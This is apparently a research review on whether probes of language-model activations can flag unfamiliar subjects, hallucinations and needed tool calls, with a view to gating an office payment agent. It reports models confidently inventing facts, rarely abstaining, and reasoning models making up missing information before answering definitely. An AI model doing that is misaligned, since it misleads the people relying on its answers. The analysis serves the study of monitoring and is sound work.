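The experiments so far don't clearly show what a familiarity signal measures, because the known names differed from the unknown ones in several ways at once. The known names were more famous and perhaps more ordinary in spelling, and the model had learned more facts about them and answered questions about them correctly more often.

The evidence suggests that the signal mostly reflects how much the model has learned about a subject, with some influence from spelling, and that it carries little information about whether a particular answer is true. This matters because a gate based on spelling would stop suppliers with odd names, and if the signal tracked only fame, the office could look up page views instead of reading the model's activations.

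### Famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka's two studies of Polish names, both from July 2026, help separate these explanations. The first tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It used the names of the athletes from the steering experiment, 42 in each group, and of as many famous, obscure and invented cities, writers and musicians. The invented names all sound plausibly Polish. The model read a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence", and Brzezinka recorded its internal activity at the last token of the question, before it wrote anything. The groups are slightly easier to separate at the last token of the name. But a rare string of letters can disturb the activations there whether or not the model knows the person, so measuring at the end of the question is more cautious.

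Alongside a linear probe, Brzezinka tested two measures of dispersion, meaning how widely activity is spread over the neurons in one layer's feed-forward network. The idea comes from physics. Recalling a fact might concentrate activity in a few neurons, while making one up might spread it out. If aᵢ is the strength of neuron i, its share of the layer's activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²,

and the two measures are

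IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ² and S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, and 1/IPR is the effective number of active neurons. S is the entropy of the shares. Suppose a layer had four neurons, with strengths 3, 1, 1 and 1. The IPR would be about 0.58, giving an effective number of about 1.7, and S would be about 0.84. If all four neurons were equally strong, the IPR would fall to 0.25, giving an effective number of 4, and S would rise to ln 4, or about 1.39.

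The better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 across all four models and all four kinds of entity. The linear probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. These figures are for the best layer, and picking the best of several dozen layers inflates the scores. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels thousands of times and repeated the whole selection, which rarely produced a score above 0.70 to 0.74. Brzezinka also chose the layer and measure using half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, where dispersion still scored 0.93 to 0.97 on average.

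Dispersion is less robust than these averages suggest. A few neurons are extremely active whatever the input, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of values before calculating the shares. In the smallest model, the entropy at layer 22 then scored about 0.94. With the top 5% capped instead, the same layer scored 0.51, which is roughly chance, although a different layer scored 0.91. Someone building a gate would have to choose both the layer and the cap in advance. The published scores also count separation in either direction, so a high score could mean that unfamiliar names spread the activity out or that they concentrated it.

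### How much of the signal is spelling?

Tokenizers tend to split rare strings, such as invented names, into more pieces, and Brzezinka matched the lengths of the names only roughly. Token count alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones, which is too low to explain the main result. The obscure athletes are a better control, since their names are as real as the famous ones. The table gives the AUROC of the better dispersion measure for each pair of groups.

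| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

The measure does about as well or better when both groups are real, which suggests that it isn't just detecting made-up spellings. A pure measure of familiarity should also fail to separate obscure names from invented ones, because the models know almost nothing about either. In the smallest model, the score of 0.699 is no better than chance could produce when the best layer is selected. In the two largest models, the measure does separate the names. Brzezinka treats these scores as an upper limit on how much spelling and plausibility contribute, and notes that the models may be partly familiar with some real names.

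The second study used a harder test. Brzezinka took 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and sorted each kind into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views over twelve months. Brzezinka then added 240 invented names, this time matched to the real ones closely enough that token count could not distinguish them. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of letters in the name, and nothing from any language model, still reached an AUROC of 0.786.

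That baseline is a better standard than 0.5 for judging an internal signal. The next table shows how well the signals separated real names from invented ones in the largest model of each of four families. The last column gives the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among real names, averaged over the four kinds of entity. A value of 1 would mean the probe ranked the names exactly by popularity, and 0 would mean there was no relationship. PLLuM is a family of existing models that its developers trained further on Polish text.

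| Model | Probe, AUROC | Dispersion, AUROC | Probe's correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.746 | 0.57 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.707 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.657 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.666 | 0.11 |

The probes beat the letter patterns by 0.07 to 0.15, so they detect more than spelling, though spelling may contribute. Dispersion did worse than the letter patterns in every model. This is consistent with its excellent scores in the first study, which compared invented names with very famous ones. Most of the real names in the second study are less famous, and a measure of familiarity should give obscure real names scores similar to those of invented ones.

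The results for Gemma and Qwen are harder to interpret. Their probes separate real names from invented ones fairly well but barely rank famous names above obscure ones. We would expect this if the probes had learned, at least partly, what real Polish names look like. A gate built on this kind of probe might pass a supplier called Tarn Hollow Packaging because its name sounds real, and a careful forger would choose such a name.

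### Popularity and what the model has read

In the Polish-trained models, the signal rises with popularity. In the Bielik family, its correlation with page views grows from 0.35 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest, and the PLLuM models range from 0.28 to 0.36. None of the Gemma-4 or Qwen3 models exceeds 0.11. Model size can't be the main reason for this difference, because the correlation is far lower in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter Bielik model.

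The best evidence that the signal depends on training comes from two before-and-after comparisons. PLLuM's developers made their 12-billion-parameter model by further training Mistral-NeMo in Polish, and their 8-billion-parameter model by doing the same with Llama 3.1. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in Mistral-NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in Llama. The names, their spelling and their division into tokens stayed the same, so the change must come from the additional training. However, Brzezinka trained each probe to separate the three most popular groups from invented names, which encourages the score to follow popularity.

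The signal also seems to depend on what each model knows, rather than on how famous someone is in Poland. When Brzezinka ran the first study's names through two Gemma-4 models, dispersion separated famous writers and cities from invented ones with scores of 0.92 to 1.00. The scores were only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local. The smaller Gemma was consistently correct about 3 of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger one about 7.

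Page views only roughly track how often a name appeared in training, so an internal signal could add information. In the second study, Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% for the least popular names to 68% for the most popular. The familiarity score still helped predict errors in both Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the kind of entity. The tests show that the score adds some information, but not that it adds much. Brzezinka also states that a gate using the probe beats one using page views alone on Bielik-11B. But the reported figures, which average the error rate among accepted answers, are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views. Lower is better for this measure elsewhere in the study, and if that is also true here, the figures favour page views.

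### Recognising a name and getting the facts right

The first study also compared familiarity with accuracy on the same names. Each Bielik model gave five answers about each famous athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded them. The probe separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly at every model size. But the number of famous athletes with five correct answers rose from 0 of 42 in the 1.5B model to 2, 10 and 19 in the larger ones. Allowing harmless omissions raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

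The strict counts are somewhat too low because strict grading marks some cut-off answers wrong. Under both gradings, accuracy rises steeply with model size, while the ability to tell famous names from invented ones is already close to its maximum in the smallest model. This comparison is easy, so familiarity could still be growing in ways it can't detect. In a typical failure, a small model identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

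A gate would be much more useful if it could detect those false answers among the familiar names. Brzezinka compared the famous athletes each model got right with those it got wrong, 42 in all, and found no consistent signal separating them. The highest probe score in an adequately sized test was 0.929, in the 11B model, but that model had failed on only nine athletes. In the test with the most even split between right and wrong answers, on the 1.5B model, the probe scored 0.584, lower than its score with randomly shuffled labels. Brzezinka concludes that the largest model may have a weak signal of correctness, but that the data don't establish one.

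Semantic entropy, the disagreement among sampled answers, predicted wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The comparison is unfair because that test also included obscure and invented athletes, for whom the sampled answers usually disagree. Sampling may also become less useful for famous names as models grow, because larger models repeat the same answer more often, including when it contains an invented detail. The average semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest.

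### Errors produced by knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain why these false answers are so hard to find. When a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it is guessing about someone it has learned nothing about. When it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using something it has learned, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. The same link would give the right answer to a different question. For their example of a right answer, Cheang and colleagues use the claim that Obama studied in Chicago. (Obama taught law there but studied elsewhere, so the example is itself a mistake of the kind the paper describes.)

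They call the Obama error an associated hallucination and the Johnston error an unassociated one. To sort real errors into these categories, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they reran the question while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name. If the model's prediction hardly changes, it would have given much the same answer about anyone, whereas a large change means the answer depended on what the model had learned about that person.

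The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token before blocking, P, and after, Q:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)].

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. An error counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. In Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

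The threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, many of which must fall below it. The unassociated group therefore probably includes errors with a moderate link to the subject as well as blind guesses, while the associated group contains only errors with a strong link.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs.

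| What the detector reads | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

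Every detector works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. With the threshold at 0.5, Cheang and colleagues caught 87% of unassociated errors at a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, but 60% of associated errors at a false-alarm rate of 32%. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed had the same weakness, with AUROCs in Llama of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

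Some of this gap follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They put an error in the unassociated group because the model made little use of the name, so a detector that reads attention to the name will naturally find it. Page views are a useful check because they come from outside the model, and they show the same gap. The team also disrupted other parts of the computation, including the activations at the name, and found that the parts that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors.

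The similarity between activations helps explain the failure. At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token activations for unassociated errors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction. They mostly reflect the wording of the question, because little information about the person has reached the last token. For correct answers and associated errors, the similarity is about 0.2. Information about each person has moved the activation in a different direction, so the associated errors share no pattern for a probe to learn.

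The same problem appeared when the researchers trained Llama to decline. They paired 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. On new questions, the trained model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so for associated errors the training was no better than declining at random. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on them to only 33%.

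*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found a similar trend by grouping questions by how often the entity in the question and the entity in the answer appear together, instead of sorting errors by what happens inside the model. As this association grew stronger, the models became more confident and more consistent, even when they were wrong. Every detection method got steadily worse, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations.

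These are factual questions put to small models, but larger commercial models make comparable mistakes. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, if a description says that a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", a model should choose Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein, but it may choose Einstein because he is so strongly linked to relativity. Eight configurations of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families got between 2.5% and 37% of 2,925 such questions wrong. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

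Hu and colleagues also tested models on everyday choices of action, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because they associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions to induce mistakes, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Nothing in the car-wash question is unfamiliar, so a familiarity gate would have no basis for stopping the answer.

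### Is there a separate signal for truth?

Several researchers have reported internal signals that do track whether an answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate, which they call the "unknown" latent. Its activation just before the answer begins predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions held back from the search for it. They wanted a latent that worked for all kinds of entity, so they compared each latent's activation on right and wrong answers separately for films, cities and songs. They then ranked the latents by their weakest difference across these types, measured in standard errors. They saw similar separations in Gemma 2 9B.

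However, the questions covered both familiar and unfamiliar entities, and a model makes more mistakes about the unfamiliar ones. So the latent could reach 0.73 mostly by finding errors due to ignorance. Testing it on associated hallucinations alone would show whether it helps with them.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations read after the model had written its answer. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, which changed the probe's prediction for some answers. For the rest, the prediction mostly stayed the same even when they removed the question and left only the model's answer, so the answer itself contained enough information for the probe.

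Luo and colleagues found that a signal that doesn't depend on the question, which might track truth, is more common for obscure subjects, where a familiarity signal already works well. For popular subjects, the probes relied more on information flowing from the question to the answer, and Cheang and colleagues found that information about the subject flows just as strongly when a model makes an associated error. Luo and colleagues used the distinction to improve detection by up to 10%, but they didn't test associated and unassociated errors separately. Their results are compatible with a truth signal for popular subjects, but don't show that it still works when something the model has learned misleads it.

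*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a truthfulness signal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The signal was strongest in the middle or later layers, and a linear probe read it almost as well as a more complex one. But on the HaluEval-QA questions, the spread of attention in the first layer also separated true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. A model has done very little processing by then, so this measure is more likely to reflect the length or wording of the answers than their truth. The same cues may also explain some of the probes' success, so high scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence against Cheang and colleagues.

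The boldest claim, that the signal tracks truth, is uncertain. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and used the resulting direction to score new answers. The score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer. It also did well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which are fairly close to associated hallucinations. But the directions for different kinds of question were almost unrelated in two of the three models compared, so one learned from science questions didn't help with misconceptions. An October 2026 listing of the same paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the team has since reversed its main conclusion.

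### The errors that get through a familiarity gate

A familiarity gate can therefore catch many errors that come from ignorance, but it misses most confident errors about familiar things. How much this matters depends on how well known the agent's subjects are. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their questions into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 94% unassociated errors and 1% associated errors. In the most popular group, they were 52% correct, 34% unassociated errors and 14% associated errors. Unassociated errors were more common even in this group, so a gate that catches only unassociated errors would still be useful.

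It would also change which errors remain. If a gate stopped each kind of answer as often as the model trained on unassociated errors declined, then out of 100 answers about the most popular people it would stop about 28 of the 34 unassociated errors, 4 of the 14 associated errors and 15 of the 52 correct answers. About 16 errors would get through, and about 10 of them would be associated, so the share of errors that are associated would rise from 29% to around 60%. This calculation is rough because the refusal rates come from people of all levels of popularity, but any gate with this weakness will shift the mix toward associated errors. The errors that reach the payment system will tend to be the ones that look most plausible, and people may be less likely to check them because there was no warning.

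Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, detect such errors by changing the question instead of measuring familiarity. In one example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions the record label Warner Bros., which fits both, and an act called All-Stars, which rules Clapton out, but the model picks Clapton. The researchers find the phrase that most affects the model's preference between the two answers, remove it, and ask again. If the original answer was wrong, the model often switches to the right one because the misleading association is gone, whereas if it was right, the model has lost a useful clue and usually becomes unsure.

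This worked well on questions about similar scientists where the model had the necessary knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.910. It takes extra runs of the model and needs two candidate answers to compare, which suits a quiz better than an open-ended task. A version for payments might hide the supplier's name and check whether the agent would still approve the invoice on the remaining evidence.

Tong and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned something false. In that case, neither removing a phrase nor sampling more answers will help, so the check has to use outside evidence. Cheang and colleagues likewise recommend combining internal signals with retrieval or fact-checking. If an invoice carries a famous supplier's name, for example, the agent can compare its account number with the one recorded in the company's own ledger for earlier payments.

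## Do models hold back when the signal says they should?

Models mostly don't hold back. Several models have activations that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, yet they answer questions about both with equal confidence. An unfamiliarity gate would add little if models already declined whenever the signal indicated unfamiliarity.

### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

In the first Polish study, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 126 athletes from each of the four Bielik models, 2,520 answers in total. Two thirds of the answers were about athletes who were obscure or didn't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified two answers as refusals, both from the largest model, one as a hedge, and the rest as direct statements. Yet a probe on the same models separated the famous athletes from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

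The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining, and Brzezinka didn't test a prompt that gave them the option of saying they didn't know. But Gemma-4-12B received the same prompt and often declined. It refused in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. So the prompt doesn't prevent refusals, and the difference between the models probably comes from how their developers trained them.

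Gemma treated obscure and invented athletes much alike. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that don't exist, similarly found that models respond to these much as they do to rare real ones. This similarity is useful for judging a gate, because invented names are easier for researchers to test, but an office agent will mostly meet suppliers that are real but obscure.

The second Polish study used 320 names per model, again with five answers each. Brzezinka found no refusals in Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B or PLLuM-12B. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 44% of the time on real names and 62% on invented ones, but its refusals depended heavily on the topic. It declined 58% of the time on real athletes, 64% on writers, 52% on musicians and 3% on cities.

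Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, added on top of what the model knows. That seems plausible, because a false claim about a person can do harm, whereas "a town in Poland" is a safe answer for most Polish place names. Either way, an office couldn't conclude from Gemma's caution about writers that it would also be careful about packaging firms.

### Why training can leave the signal unused

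Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false answers arise in one stage of training and persist through the next. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The model can't work out a birthday that it hasn't properly learned. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

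The second stage could teach the model to decline such questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who train and select models for high scores will favour the guesser, even if the questions it can't answer are clearly identifiable from its activations.

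Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Penalties for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a mistake cost three points, guessing would earn

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 75%. The model would then score better by using any internal signal that helped predict p. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would be enough, since all the other tests would still reward guessing.

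Human ratings can push in the same direction. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. It can then score a plausible but made-up answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

These arguments concern incentives and don't establish what happened in any particular model. There is also contrary evidence. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories, and Gemma's developers evidently got it to decline. Still, the incentives are a reasonable explanation for why models like Bielik almost never refuse even though the signal is strong.

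### Reasoning makes models more accurate but less willing to abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models which reason at length before answering notice less often that they can't answer. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. Others left out essential information. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

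A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Average recall barely changed across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting the models reason at greater length made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally even less likely to abstain. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite final answer.

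Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a series of models saved after each stage of training. The models abstained less after the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. This fits the argument about scoring, since such a reward gives the model no credit for abstaining.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

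The models in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The benchmark also covers more than unfamiliarity. Dogs, prednisone and milligrams are all familiar, so the dosage question would not trigger an unfamiliarity gate. Detecting that a fact is missing would require a different score.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Instead of declining, an agent can look something up. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to test whether models call tools when they need them. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools, and covers three reasons a model might need one: a calculation is too large to do reliably, a fact is outside what the model has learned, or a procedure has too many steps to follow without mistakes. Each environment has easy, medium and hard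 tasks. An easy factual task, for example, is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to answer a question about a place that exists only in the benchmark's documents.

Sun and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model attempt every task without tools. If a model failed a task, they labelled that task as one where the model needed a tool. Then they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, using 900 tasks for training and 2,250 for testing. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the models.

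The models' behaviour matched their need for tools much less well. On these tasks, they usually erred by calling tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve without tools. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones. When asked to reason first about whether it needed a tool, Llama 3.1 8B described calling one without producing a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

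Sun and colleagues then used the probe's score to choose how the model's reply began. If the score was below a threshold, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool". If it was above, the reply began with a statement that the model needed a tool. The table shows the average change from normal behaviour across the six models.

| Method | Change in tool calls per task | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on hard tasks |
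|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning that tools are expensive | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −11.1 points |
| Probe writes the first sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 points | −0.8 points |

The probe achieved nearly the same saving with a much smaller loss of accuracy. These are averages, and the results varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 5.2 in Llama 3.3 70B. The larger Llama also made about the same number of calls at every threshold, so the sentence had little effect on it. That may be acceptable when the aim is to save money on searches, but a gate on payments has to block the action whatever the model writes next.

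For an office agent, making too few lookups is a worse error than making too many, which is fairly harmless. Llama 3.3 70B made too few on tasks that required three dependent steps. It made 985 calls on 450 such tasks and got 62.4% right. With the probe, it made 1,789 calls and got 80.3% right.

The probe may partly detect how hard a task looks, because long numbers make trillion-scale arithmetic easy to recognise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. Difficulty levels alone can't explain the result, since the probe also ranked tasks well within each level. But the same probe was weaker on six existing sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80, and training a new probe on each set gave 0.64 to 0.84. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also reports a weaker signal on agents' individual steps. Its counts imply that the probes were right about 75% of the time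 for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, compared with 85–89% on When2Tool.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, applied a stricter test of need. They ran each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as needed if the model failed even once. By this standard, four small models made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. Based on their counts for TruthfulQA, the models searched on only 26–43% of the questions where they needed to and 17–34% of those where they didn't, so their decisions to search were only loosely related to need.

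To find where the connection fails, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the last layers, at the token just before the reply, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. In most of the mistaken decisions, the first probe correctly classified whether a tool was needed, but the model did not act accordingly. They call this a knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" is a strong word for it, because the researchers trained the probe on labels taken from ten test runs, and the model may be unable to use the information the probe extracts.

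An outside controller can still use the information. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when the first probe indicated a need and blocked it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced wrong decisions from 42% to 9% in Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, the reductions were from 30% to 20% and from 29% to 16%, respectively. The smaller gains on TruthfulQA make sense, because it is harder to judge a factual question's difficulty from its wording than a sum's difficulty from its length.

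### Train the model or put a gate outside it?

One remedy is to train the model to decline, ask or look things up. This is useful for an office that rents its agent and can't read the model's activations. A trained model can also explain what it is missing, for instance by asking which of two attached invoices to pay, whereas a gate only produces a score. But the training has to teach the model when to act and when to hold back, and the refusal training on associated errors described earlier largely failed at this.

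Sun and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the probe. They fine-tuned three models on 900 examples, with a direct answer where the model could manage alone and a tool call where it couldn't. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but tool calls fell noticeably in only one model. Even full fine-tuning on 6,000 examples didn't reduce Qwen3-4B's tool calls, which rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. The probe, trained on 900 examples in seconds, reduced them to 0.58 per task, while accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%. The fine-tuned models had learned to solve the tasks better without learning when to use a tool. Sun and colleagues caution that a training method aimed more directly at that decision might succeed.

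The other remedy is to leave the model unchanged and put a gate outside it. The operator can change the gate's threshold without retraining the model, and the gate works even if the developer never trained the model to decline. Brzezinka tested such gates on questions, using the largest model from each of the four families and 320 names per model.

The test used risk-coverage curves. A gate ranks the questions by how reliable it estimates the model's answers to be, from most to least. Coverage is the share of questions the model gets to answer, starting from the top of the ranking, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The curve shows how risk changes as the gate lets the model answer more questions. The average risk over all levels of coverage is called mean selective error here, and lower is better.

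Suppose there are five questions, and the gate ranks them so that the answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The risk is 0 if the model answers only the first question or the first two, 1/3 if it answers three, 1/4 if it answers four and 2/5 if it answers all five. The mean of these five risks is about 0.20. A random ranking would average 0.40, the same as the overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.13, because answering four or five of the questions means including at least one wrong answer.

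In the main comparison, Brzezinka tested a probe that scores the question before the model answers against semantic entropy over five sampled answers. A name counted as an error if most of the five answers about it were wrong.

| Gate | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, after five answers | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.708 |
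| Probe, before any answer | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.797 |
| No gate (overall error rate) | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.835 |

All these numbers are high because the test is very hard. Most of the names are obscure, and the error rates imply that when the three models that never decline answer about the 80 invented names, all their answers count as wrong. Qwen3-14B got only 7 of 320 names right, so by my arithmetic even a perfect ranking would have scored about 0.90. The probe's 0.923 is quite good by comparison. But the invented names also make the test easier for the probe, because Brzezinka trained it to separate real names from invented ones.

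On average, semantic entropy looks clearly better. Nearly all of that advantage comes from Gemma, where the probe did worse than having no gate.

### When a refusal counts as a correct answer

The Gemma result is mostly a product of the scoring. The grading model had to label each answer correct or incorrect, and it usually labelled refusals correct. (Brzezinka gives the share as about 88% in the main text, but the counts in a footnote imply 60%.) Gemma refuses most often when asked about unfamiliar people, whom the probe correctly ranks last. It answers questions about familiar names, which the probe ranks first, but usually gets them wrong. The top of the ranking therefore contained many errors, while many refusals scored as correct were at the bottom.

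Semantic entropy also benefits from the same labels. Five refusals mean roughly the same thing, so they have low entropy and rank at the top, and the grader counts them as successes. The score therefore partly detects that Gemma has already declined, which an office could see by reading the reply.

When Brzezinka removed the refusals, Gemma's error rate rose from 0.60 to about 0.90, and none of the gates ranked its remaining answers usefully. Gemma gave mostly correct answers for only 13 of the 149 real names it answered questions about, so there were few good answers for a gate to pick out. Across the other three models, the probe and semantic entropy are nearly tied, with averages of 0.825 and 0.817. A fairer test would record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because refusing to pay a genuine invoice and paying a forged one have very different consequences.

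The probe's scores also needed rescaling before they could serve as probabilities of error. As trained, they differed from the actual error rates by 41 to 64 percentage points on average. Fitting them to graded answers reduced the gap to 6 points or less. A small gap is weak evidence of a useful gate when nearly every answer is wrong, because a gate could have no gap at all by assigning every question the same probability, which wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

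The probe is the better default because it is about as accurate as semantic entropy, takes less compute, and can trigger a supplier lookup before the agent has written anything. Semantic entropy could still be worth the extra compute for rare, high-stakes actions, since an agent can draft a payment five times without sending it.

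## Can a monitor tell that a whole situation is new?

A monitor can measure how far an agent's activations are from those recorded in earlier successful runs. This distance separates failed runs from successful ones moderately well, but much less well when a failure leaves no other trace. Unlike the signals in the previous sections, the distance doesn't depend on a particular name and needs no labelled failures. In principle, it could therefore detect the midnight payment request in which the supplier, the bank and the amount are all ordinary but the combination isn't.

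### Measuring distance from the ordinary

The simplest novelty score is the distance between a new activation x and μ, the average of the agent's activations in some ordinary cases. But this score ignores how ordinary cases vary.

Suppose we describe each payment request with two numbers, the amount and the approver's seniority, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Large payments usually have senior approval, so the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9. A request at (2, 2) is a large payment that a director approved, and a request at (2, −2) is an equally large payment that a trainee approved. Both are √8, or about 2.8, from the average, although only the second breaks the usual pattern.

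The Mahalanobis distance takes the pattern into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

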